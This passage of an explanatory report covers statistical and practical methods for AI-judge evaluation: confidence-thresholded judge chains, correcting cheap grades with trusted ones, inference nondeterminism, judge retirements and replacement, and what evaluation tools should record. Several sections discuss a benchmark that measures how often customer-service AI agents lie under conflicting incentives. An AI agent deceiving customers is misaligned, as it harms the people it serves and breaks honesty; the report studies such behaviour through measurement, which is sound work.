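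Suppose at one threshold the judge disagrees with people on 20 of 200 comparisons. The upper confidence bound on its disagreement rate is about 13%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, it disagrees on 42 of 300. The observed rate of 14% would be acceptable, but the upper bound of about 17% is too high, so the software returns to the previous threshold. Each judge in the chain gets its own threshold, and if no judge's confidence reaches its threshold, the comparison gets no verdict.

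The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence that tends to rise with accuracy, but a bad measure leaves most comparisons without a verdict. Jung and colleagues found that judges were badly overconfident when asked to state their confidence. The researchers instead showed the judge a few examples of one annotator's choices, asked for a verdict, and repeated this with examples from other annotators. They counted a verdict as confident if it was consistent across these simulated annotators.

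One test of the method used public chatbot comparisons and a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These judges are old, but the method for setting thresholds doesn't depend on the models. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain reached the target in 91% of 1,000 trials and gave a verdict on 63% of comparisons. GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of those verdicts.

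That version used five simulated annotators and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about each comparison. With one simulated annotator, the chain still gave a verdict on 61% of comparisons and cost 34% less than GPT-4. Lowering the target to 80% raised coverage to 78% and cut the cost to about a fifth of GPT-4's. Most evaluators would get better value from one simulated annotator than from five.

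Jung and colleagues' cheap judges were hardly better at spotting their own errors than Lail and Markham's. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 both scored 0.63 on one standard dataset, while Lail and Markham's variation among grades scored 0.60 on the same measure. Escalation was worthwhile for Jung and colleagues because the price gap between judges was larger, they used human labels to set the thresholds, and the judges could decline the hardest cases.

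People agreed with one another less on the comparisons that the chain skipped (82%) than on those it judged (90%), so the skipped ones were not a random selection. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) warn in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can bias an overall score if a model does better or worse on the skipped items. The publisher could have its teacher grade the skipped essays, but it shouldn't leave them out of the average.

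### Correcting many cheap grades with a few good ones

An evaluator who wants only an average doesn't need to know which of the cheap judge's grades are wrong. Arawjo's advice to estimate a judge's bias from a small human-graded subset relies on this. One such method is prediction-powered inference, which calculates

estimate = average cheap grade on all items + average of (trusted grade − cheap grade) on the sample

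Suppose the cheap judge grades 500 essays and gives them an average of 3.4. A teacher grades a random 100 of the same essays. On those 100, the judge's average is 3.5 and the teacher's is 3.9, so the judge is 0.4 too harsh. Adding 0.4 to 3.4 gives a corrected estimate of 3.8. On average, this correction cancels the judge's bias, whatever its cause, provided that the teacher's sample is random.

A refined version multiplies the cheap grades by a weight in both terms. If the judge's grades turn out to be unrelated to the teacher's, the weight goes to zero and leaves the teacher's plain average. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

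σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where σ² is the variance of the trusted grades, n is the number of trusted grades, N is the number of cheap ones, and ρ is the correlation between the two on the same items. With n = 100, N = 500 and a correlation of 0.6, the result is as precise as 140 teacher grades would be without a judge. With a correlation of 0.8, it is as precise as 205.

The trusted grader can also be an expensive model, which raises the question of how to divide a budget between the two. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. If a cheap grade costs C and an expensive one H, the total cost is N × C + n × H. Choosing n and N to minimize the variance at a given cost gives

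variance compared with buying only expensive grades = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(C/H))²

With a correlation of 0.8 and a price ratio of 100, the remaining variance is (0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1)², or about 46%. The table gives the remaining variance for other combinations.

| Correlation | Threefold price gap | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No gain | No gain | 84% |
| 0.8 | No gain | 73% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 52% | 28% |

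A threefold gap, like the one between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4, is too small to be useful unless the two judges agree very closely.

The best share of items to grade expensively is √(C/H × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²), which is 7.5% in the 46% example. At the two prices used throughout, $0.0016 and $0.162 per grade, 500 expensive grades cost $81. The publisher could get the same precision for about $37 by buying 2,724 cheap grades and 204 expensive ones.

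That plan needs 2,724 essays instead of 500, and the formula includes no cost for the extra essays. When each attempt by an AI agent costs as much as an expensive grade, correction saves less than 2%, because most of the budget goes on attempts.

### Choosing which items to check

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive an equivalent rule for random checks, then improve on it by making each item's chance of getting an expensive grade proportional to the error they expect from the cheap judge. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each correction by the item's chance of selection, so the correction for an essay with a one-in-four chance counts four times.

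This method is safer than escalation. If the cheap judge's confidence is misleading, escalation leaves errors in the final result, but this method's estimate stays right on average and only its error bar widens.

The main experiment estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on public chatbot questions. The expensive rating was the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, active selection needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone. The method accurately estimates how often Gemini would favor GPT-4, which may differ from how often people would.

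The researchers took the settings for that experiment from comparisons between other models. The gain was smaller when they first had to learn the settings from 200 expensively rated examples. On the ordinary datasets, active selection added little to random checking. It helped clearly when the researchers kept only the pairs that appeared easiest or hardest for the cheap judge, which made the judge's likely errors easier to locate. The method would often have done far better with perfect knowledge of those errors, so here too it is limited by how well the judge can identify its own mistakes.

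*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to several judges at different prices. The method uses a small set of fully graded items, 250 in the main experiments, to estimate how the judges' verdicts relate to the trusted ones and to one another. It then calculates how many items each judge or combination of judges should grade. In all three experiments, this gave a lower error than correcting with any single judge or with all the judges on every item.

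The best mix of judges depended on the budget. For public votes between two chatbots, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best single judge to correct on a small budget, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro became worthwhile on a larger one. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because it cost more than Flash and its verdicts correlated no better with the votes.

In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical solutions for errors, and the researchers recorded its verdict after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made the verdicts on individual solutions more accurate but did not generally reduce the bias in the estimated share of correct solutions, whereas the simple correction did reduce it. An evaluator who needs an unbiased average may therefore benefit more from a few trusted labels than from longer reasoning by the judge.

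*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method for choosing which models to run on each item and whether to buy a trusted label for it. One test estimated how often AI-written summaries of hospital laboratory results matched the patient's record. Before calling either model, the method used simple features, such as the length of the note, to predict where the models would go wrong. The method can narrow the confidence interval, but the gains varied with prices, error patterns and budgets. The budget also excludes the labelled examples needed to set up the method, which are an extra cost for anyone who doesn't already have them.

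### Why the newest models gain least

Cheap grades cannot entirely replace expert labels, even if the grades are free. However large N is, the variance stays above 1 − ρ² of its original value, so the number of expert labels can fall by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen labels, no other unbiased method does better unless it also models how the judge behaves on particular questions. They also prove that ρ² is at most one-half when the judge is right no more often than the model under test, so such a judge can at best halve the number of expert labels.

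An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes would reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Experts would no longer need to check the 800 answers it accepts, but they would still have to estimate how many of the 200 rejected answers are wrong, and a proportion is hardest to estimate when the split is even. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so the experts would need 56% as many labels.

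Other judges with the same accuracy are less useful. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the model under test is right wherever the judge is right. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer and accepts it, so the judge rejects only correct answers. Among such models, a better one gets a lower score, so the ranking is exactly reversed. In this situation the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most 11%.

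High agreement doesn't rule out serious bias. A judge that agrees with the experts 85% of the time could still overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. In the worst case, the evaluator could trust the ranking of two models only if their scores differed by more than 30 points. Reliably ranking two models 2 points apart would require 99% agreement.

Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU and MT-Bench. When the judge gave simple right-or-wrong verdicts, the best possible saving was below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly, but it stayed below two when the model under test was stronger than the judge. These models are from 2024 and earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which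 models an evaluator uses.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model under test, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. Judging can be this much easier when the judge has a reference solution, or when answers are hard to find but easy to check. This may also explain how Angelopoulos and colleagues needed only 40% of the budget. The limit doesn't apply if their cheap judge agreed with the expensive one more often than GPT-4 won its comparisons, and it may have, because they had trained it to imitate the expensive judge.

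When an evaluator tests a new leading model on tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, it should plan to collect at least half as many expert labels as it would need without a judge. Halving the labelling is still valuable when labelling takes thousands of hours, as in OSWorld-Pro. The evaluator also needs fresh labels for each model, because the judge may score some models too high and others too low. If the publisher compares four models and wants 100 teacher grades to correct each model's score, the teacher will have to grade 400 essays.

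## Why does a repeated evaluation give a different result?

The corrections in the previous section assume the judge grades the full set as it graded the sample. But a judge can give the same essay a different grade a minute later. Sometimes the cause is deliberate randomness or a rounding error, and sometimes a company has replaced the model.

### Random choice of tokens

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Suppose the judge, grading the school-hours essay, gives "4" a probability of 55%, "3" 40% and "5" 5%. If the software picks at random with these probabilities, five repeats will all give the same grade only about 6% of the time.

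The temperature setting, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 turns 55%, 40% and 5% into about 65%, 34% and 1%. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Testers who want repeatable grades usually set the temperature to zero, but some newer models don't allow it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface removes the setting.

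### Rounding at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but the model's probabilities can change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, the format can only represent numbers about 0.0078 apart, so the total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, but 1 if either is added to 1 first.

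- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

The order of additions can depend on how busy the server is, because providers process many customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graphics processor (GPU) adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone in its batch, the GPU splits the sum between two of its processing units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, each unit already has enough work, so one unit adds all four numbers in sequence. Other customers' requests can therefore change the last digits of the publisher's result.

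LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differing results. It builds on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that a common explanation, parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. Like batch size, the type and number of GPUs can change the order in which numbers are added, and so the result.

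These tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched for long.

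Longer responses have more chances to diverge. If each token has a probability p of changing, the probability that a response of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a 1 in 500 chance of differing between two runs, the chance of at least one difference is about 10% for a 50-token verdict and 94% for 1,400 tokens of reasoning. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements across different GPUs that are roughly in line with this rate. A judge that reasons at length will therefore seldom produce the same text twice, although it may still reach the same grade.

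### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 setups. Each setup used one of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
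|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The abstract understates the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". If 12 results have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and the percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses would vary about as much. The same model's standard deviation was about one point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. A judge's average over several hundred essays should also vary far less than nine points from rounding alone.

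Cooper and colleagues found that the text models generate is much less stable than their scores. They ran three small models on three types of GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. Even on the same type of GPU, up to 25% of paired runs produced different text.

They also found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days had slightly different input. This alone changed the output on up to 37.6% of problems, and it looked just like a hardware effect until they held the date constant. Comparing the exact text sent to the judge in two runs is an easy way to rule this out.

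### What identical output costs

Batch-invariant computation removes the effect of other requests by adding numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. LMSYS added it to SGLang, a popular program for running open-weight models. In one LMSYS test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in batch-invariant mode.

This takes longer because the fixed order is often not the fastest. LMSYS reports a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines' version and an average slowdown of 34% for its own two faster versions. Gond and colleagues later measured SGLang's deterministic mode on another model, and Zhao and colleagues measured a similar mode in vLLM, a rival program. Both report the drop in throughput, the amount of text generated per second. The table shows these drops as extra running time.

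| Date | Software and models | Drop in throughput | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Thinking Machines' version | – | 62% |
| September 2025 | SGLang with Qwen3-8B | – | 34% on average |
| January 2026 | SGLang with Llama 3.1 8B | 24–36% | 32–56% |
| August 2026 | vLLM with three large models | up to 74% | up to 285% |

The last row doesn't mean that the technique got slower, because Zhao and colleagues tested much larger models and different software.

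Both teams also propose methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues' method generates text at full speed, rechecks it in groups of a fixed size, and regenerates everything after the first mismatch. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them, cutting throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while the new method kept it at 911.

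Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad every batch with dummy requests to keep its size constant. Throughput was 15–324% higher than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits large evaluations, which fill most of each batch with real requests, but it wastes computation when only a few requests are running. All outputs matched in their repeatability check, but the check covered only 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens per prompt.

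Neither method guarantees the same output on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which makes rounding errors much smaller. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, this cut the share of problems whose text differed between GPUs to about 0.5% or less. Cooper and colleagues' own method also fixes the order of most additions, and it ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues'. With it, only one problem in all their tests still produced different text.

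Testers can use these methods only if they run the model themselves or find a host that offers them. The added cost is modest for a cheap open-weight judge. If the price rose in line with the running time, the worst slowdown in the table would raise the cost of the publisher's 48,000 cheap judge calls from $77 to about $300. The methods may not be worth the trouble when testers need only the average of a large evaluation, because noise between identical calls mostly averages out, as it did in Messing's safety example.

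### Hosts, updates and retirements

A tester who calls a judge over the internet may not know which machine or even which model is answering. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, each with its own hardware and software. Grayzel used a service that passed requests to a changing pool of hosts, which may explain part of the two-point spread between runs of his cheap judges. He advises choosing one host and recording which host served each request.

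Lushtaku and colleagues warn that a company can also update a closed model without telling its users. A name with a date in it, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, identifies a particular version, while a general name like "GPT-4o" may not. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft planned to start automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on its cloud on March 9, 2026. A tester who missed the announcement could have compared scores from two different judges under the same name.

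A model's retirement is easier to notice because requests to it fail. The table shows the status of the judges in RAND's February 2026 experiment. The dates come from Anthropic and OpenAI and apply to their own services.

| Judge | Status in early December 2026 | Last day of service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retired | November 30, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Available | January 14, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Available | January 22, 2027 |
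| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight, so anyone with a copy can run it | None for saved copies |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Within a year of publication, at least three of the five judges will no longer be available through their makers' services. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini, which generated most of RAND's altered responses, on the same day as GPT-4o. The saved responses will still be usable, but nobody will be able to generate new ones with the same model through OpenAI's standard service.

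Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, though its page lists only three months' notice for GPT-4o. Other companies that offer the models set their own retirement dates. GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop both Claude 4.5 models from its Copilot coding assistant on September 1, months before Anthropic's dates. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which Anthropic plans to keep until at least mid-2027.

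New benchmarks have the same problem. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to decide whether customer-service agents lied in more than 18,000 conversations. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, so anyone who adds a model to the benchmark after that will probably need a different judge. Evaluation software can also be discontinued. OpenAI lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted evaluation tool.

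Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers who need them for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past models available again, but has not set a date. Until then, an open-weight judge is the safer choice for an evaluation that has to last more than a year or so.

### When the judge changes

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined what happens when an evaluator switches to a bigger or newer judge. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Some experiments also included two judges from other developers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen judges matched the reference verdicts on four datasets, and which of all the judges did best.

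| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (three-level grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A model nearly 20 times as large did much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first increase in size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy to 61.7%. Yang and colleagues tested each step between neighboring sizes or releases on the three datasets of pairs. After they corrected for the 18 tests, only that first increase was significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Each MiniMax release was within 2.2 points of the one before.

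The MiniMax releases may still differ, because on a few hundred items the test could easily miss a real difference of three or four points. The audit measured the judges' accuracy, not the scores they gave each model, so it can't show how much a leaderboard would change.

The stronger judges were also less biased. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the two responses swapped places, while the MiniMax releases did so on 12–15%. Adding harmless padding to a response affected 55% of the small Qwen model's verdicts and about 13% of MiniMax's. But newer releases were not necessarily less biased. M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, changed its verdict on 14.7% of swapped pairs, which was at the top of MiniMax's range.

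Accuracy and position bias had a correlation of −0.96 across the eight Qwen and MiniMax judges. This is partly because a judge that picks a different response when their order is swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders.

### Replacing a judge

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before they switch. For a judge, the requests should contain stored outputs from earlier evaluations. If the publisher generated new essays for the new judge, it couldn't tell whether a higher average came from the judge or the essays.

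Suppose the old and new judges grade the same 100 stored essays, and the publisher counts a 5 or 6 as a pass. The judges agree on 88 essays. The new judge passes 10 that the old one failed, and fails 2 that the old one passed. If the judges were equally lenient, the 12 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would happen only about 4% of the time. The new judge is probably more lenient. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used in their audit.

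The test doesn't show which judge is right. To find out, the teacher can regrade the 12 disputed essays without knowing either judge's verdict, which takes far less time than regrading all 100. The publisher should also check how often the software failed to read a verdict. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for response A, so a judge that formatted its replies differently could have appeared biased towards A.

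Regrading every model's stored essays with the new judge is safer than subtracting the judge's extra leniency from all its future scores, because a judge can be lenient with one model's essays and strict with another's. For four models with 100 essays each, regrading takes 400 calls, which cost about $65 even at the expensive judge's price. All the published scores will then come from the same judge.

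Stored outputs are still useful after a judge model is retired. Nobody can get new grades from Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's service, but a publisher that kept the essays and Sonnet's grades can have the new judge grade the same essays and compare the two sets of grades. But the publisher can't measure how consistent Sonnet's grades were unless it repeated the grading before Sonnet was retired.

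### Repeatable but uncertain

Exact repetition makes faults much easier to find. If a deterministic pipeline gave the school-hours essay a 4 yesterday and gives it a 3 after a software update, the update caused the change. Without determinism, the publisher would need many repeats to tell a fault from random variation. Gond and colleagues list regression tests, safety audits and evaluation runs among the tasks that need repeatable output, and LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

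However, Messing points out that temperature zero can hide how uncertain a model is. The judge in the first example gave "4" a probability of 55% and "3" a probability of 40%. With greedy decoding on a deterministic system, it returns a 4 every time, just as it would if the probability of a 4 were 99%. The publisher would see perfect consistency even though a 3 was almost as likely.

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero and reporting the average of several runs with error bars, if the budget allows. For a single run with greedy decoding, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic. Repeated sampling can't correct errors that a judge makes consistently. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar at a temperature of 0.7, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

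Testers who run their own judge can vary its random choices between runs and still repeat any run exactly. In SGLang's deterministic mode, each request can include a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The publisher can grade an essay five times at a temperature of 1 with five different seeds, see how far the grades spread, and later replay any of the five on the same setup.

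## What must a tool record and release so that others can repeat a test?

A judge can grade an essay again under the same conditions only if someone kept the essay, the prompt and the settings. The more of the test others want to repeat, the more the tool must keep. A repeat can cost anywhere from almost nothing to thousands of dollars.

### Four levels of repetition

| What the checker does | What the checker needs | Cost |
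|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the statistics | Every verdict and the analysis code | Almost nothing |
| Regrades the stored outputs | The outputs, the rubric, the judge's prompt, and the judge or a replacement | PaperBench: about $1,320 |
| Regenerates the perturbations | The original responses, the editing instructions, a model to write the edits and people to review them | The publisher's 500-essay test: about $1,840 to $10,660 |
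| Reruns the model under test | The items, the agent's software and access to the model | PaperBench: about $9,500 |

The PaperBench figures are Hugging Face's estimates for one agent attempting all 20 papers once, with o3-mini as the judge. PaperBench has no perturbations, so the third row uses the publisher's test, including the new grades. Regrading can cost more than rerunning. With o1 as the judge, regrading the 20 attempts would cost about $16,600, more than a new run graded by o3-mini.

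*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* recomputed a sample of its results from GPT-5.1's stored verdicts and reproduced the published figures exactly. It then had other judges regrade the same conversations. Every judge's grades showed that agents lied more often when told to lie than when they only had an incentive to. But judges that had agreed less well with human labels sometimes gave very different figures for how often the lies succeeded or the customer caught them.

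Finally, they ran new conversations with three of the models. The rate of lying changed by 3 percentage points on average when the agents had been told to lie, and by 9 points when they had only an incentive. Each rate came from at most eight cases, so a single case could move it by 12.5 points.

Judging cost about a cent per conversation, so regrading one model's 1,008 conversations would cost at most about $10. New conversations would cost about $125 at Claude Opus 4.5 prices, mostly for the agent under test.

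Repeating a test can cost less than the first run because the software reuses saved files, and the tester may not notice. If a tester runs the RAND harness again in the same output folder, the harness writes only the missing edits and skips responses with saved grades. JudgeArena, the software from Lushtaku and colleagues, reuses stored responses from the models under test, so a second run may only regrade them. A tester who wants to measure how much the results vary has to start without the old files.

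### What belongs in the run record

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version and host of every model | A replaced judge can look like a change in the model under test |
| Full prompts and rubric, as sent | Nobody can tell a reworded instruction from a change in the judge |
| Sampling settings and seeds, including default values | A later run may use a different temperature, reasoning effort or output limit |
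| Software versions | A change in how the software reads verdicts can look like a change in the judge |
| Hashes of the data | Two teams may unknowingly use different versions of the same dataset |
| Raw outputs of the model under test and the judge | Nobody can regrade the responses or check that the software read the verdicts correctly |
| Every verdict, with the item's identifier | Readers can't recompute the average or compare two judges item by item |
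| Failed calls and retries | Missing verdicts may bias the score, and the cost looks too low |
| Human edits | Readers can't tell what the generating model wrote from what a reviewer fixed |
| Token counts and prices | Nobody can update the cost when prices change |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the hash, so two teams can check that they have the same data by comparing a few dozen characters. But nobody can reconstruct the data from its hash, so the tester has to keep the file too.

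Failed calls are easy to overlook. In the deception study, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned some malformed replies when it regraded the conversations, and the software counted each one as "no lie". Anyone who saw only the final rates would think the agents were slightly more honest than Haiku's readable verdicts indicated.

Reporting a few extra counts can prevent this confusion. Lushtaku and colleagues publish a sample record of 30 comparisons, with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts. The reported win rate is 14.3%. Readers can tell from the counts that the software dropped the missing verdicts and treated each tie as half a win, since (3 + 1)/28 is 14.3%. If it had counted the missing verdicts as wins, the rate would have been 20%.

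Limits on output length matter too. In one experiment, a small model called EuroLLM-1.7B reached its limit on 24% of its responses. Readers who didn't know this might attribute its low scores entirely to poor ability. The limit may have done little harm in this case, because many of the responses that reached a limit appeared to be of little use anyway.

Storing raw text costs very little. If each of the publisher's 48,000 judge calls returned 1,400 tokens, the replies would take up roughly 300 megabytes. Agent transcripts are larger, but they also cost much more to regenerate.

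### What three tools save

Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The table compares the saved files listed in the documentation for Inspect, JudgeArena and the RAND harness.

| | JudgeArena | RAND harness | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Yes, including defaults | Yes, including defaults | Yes, including changes made during the run |
| Software versions | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
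| Data | Hash of the item numbers | Full text of the altered responses | Full text and identifier of each item |
| Individual verdicts | Yes | Only with a certain setting | Yes |
| Failures | Missing verdicts and limits reached | Not listed | Errors, retries and limits reached |
| Human changes | Not listed | Reviewers' decisions and edits | Changes to scores, with author and reason |
| Token counts | When available | Not listed | For each item and model |

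JudgeArena's record is thorough, but the claim that it is enough to "fully reconstruct any evaluation" is too strong. Its data hash covers the chosen items' numbers but not their text, so the hash would stay the same if someone corrected question 12. The listed fields also omit which host served a request and a fingerprint of the judge's weights. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that hosted models and variation between GPU runs make exact repetition impossible.

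The RAND harness may discard its most useful output, the individual verdicts. According to RAND's user guide, the harness saves them only if a setting called overwrite_results is true, and the guide's examples set it to false. When it is false, new scores stay in memory only until the run ends. A careful user might choose false to protect earlier results and lose the new ones. The publisher could pay for 48,000 grades and be left with only a report of averages. RAND's developer guide lists the verdict files among the normal outputs, so users may not realize that they need to change the setting.

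For agent transcripts, the harness also saves a summary and debugging files that help explain each edit. But according to RAND's guide, if a user rewrites the planner's or editor's instructions, the software stores the new versions in an input folder. Anyone who shares the test should include that folder as well as the outputs.

Inspect saves the most by default. It writes a log for every evaluation task, even one that fails partway, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. It keeps the exact requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, but one option saves them all. It can also export the settings from an old log as a file for starting a new run.

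UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists two fields that the other tools' documentation doesn't mention. One shows whether the code had uncommitted changes when the run began, which would mean the recorded version isn't exactly the code that ran. The other shows when a request fell back to a different model. The page lists no dataset hash, but the log contains each item's text, so anyone with the log can calculate one.

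Recomputing someone else's results in Inspect can be a security risk. If the log uses a custom measure, Inspect may need to run code that came with the evaluation, and UK AISI warns users to allow this only for logs they trust.

### Did RAND release its results?

Dev and colleagues link to the harness's code in their paper but don't mention releasing the altered responses or the judges' verdicts. Their page for the tool on RAND's website describes the code's open-source license but also doesn't mention any data. In February 2026, their code repository listed no packaged releases, so readers had no packaged version to match to the published results.

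The missing files would show whether the HarmBench tests all used the same responses and whether GPT-4o mini changed anything besides the blank lines in the essays. Token counts could explain why GPT-4o cost more than twice as much as Claude on the essays.

The files would also be small. Four judges each graded roughly 270 altered responses, so the verdicts would fit in a spreadsheet of about 1,100 entries. RAND might reasonably withhold the responses that contain harmful text, but that is no reason to withhold the essays or the verdicts on any benchmark.

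### A shared format

Even complete records are hard to compare if tools organize them differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format and a public repository for evaluation results. The project has converters for Inspect and other popular software. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions.

The format can hold results for individual items as well as overall scores, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever* documentation. One entry in the *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives the model grok-2-1212 an accuracy of 0.0385 on GAIA, a test of AI assistants. It names the outside evaluator, Arcadia Impact, and the exact version of Inspect. The score is equal to one success in 26 tasks. If that was the whole test, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 19%. Readers can't work out this interval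 from the accuracy alone, because they also need the number of tasks.

Contributors can also send a score to the model's page on Hugging Face, as the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains. The score includes a link to the full record, so readers can check how the evaluator got it.

Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, proposes to use the format for AI evaluations and to record the versions of the model, harness, dataset, rubric and judge. OpenEval proposes a separate repository in which each entry combines an item's content, the responses to it and its statistics. A second format would be inconvenient, but converting between two documented formats is easier than extracting numbers from papers.

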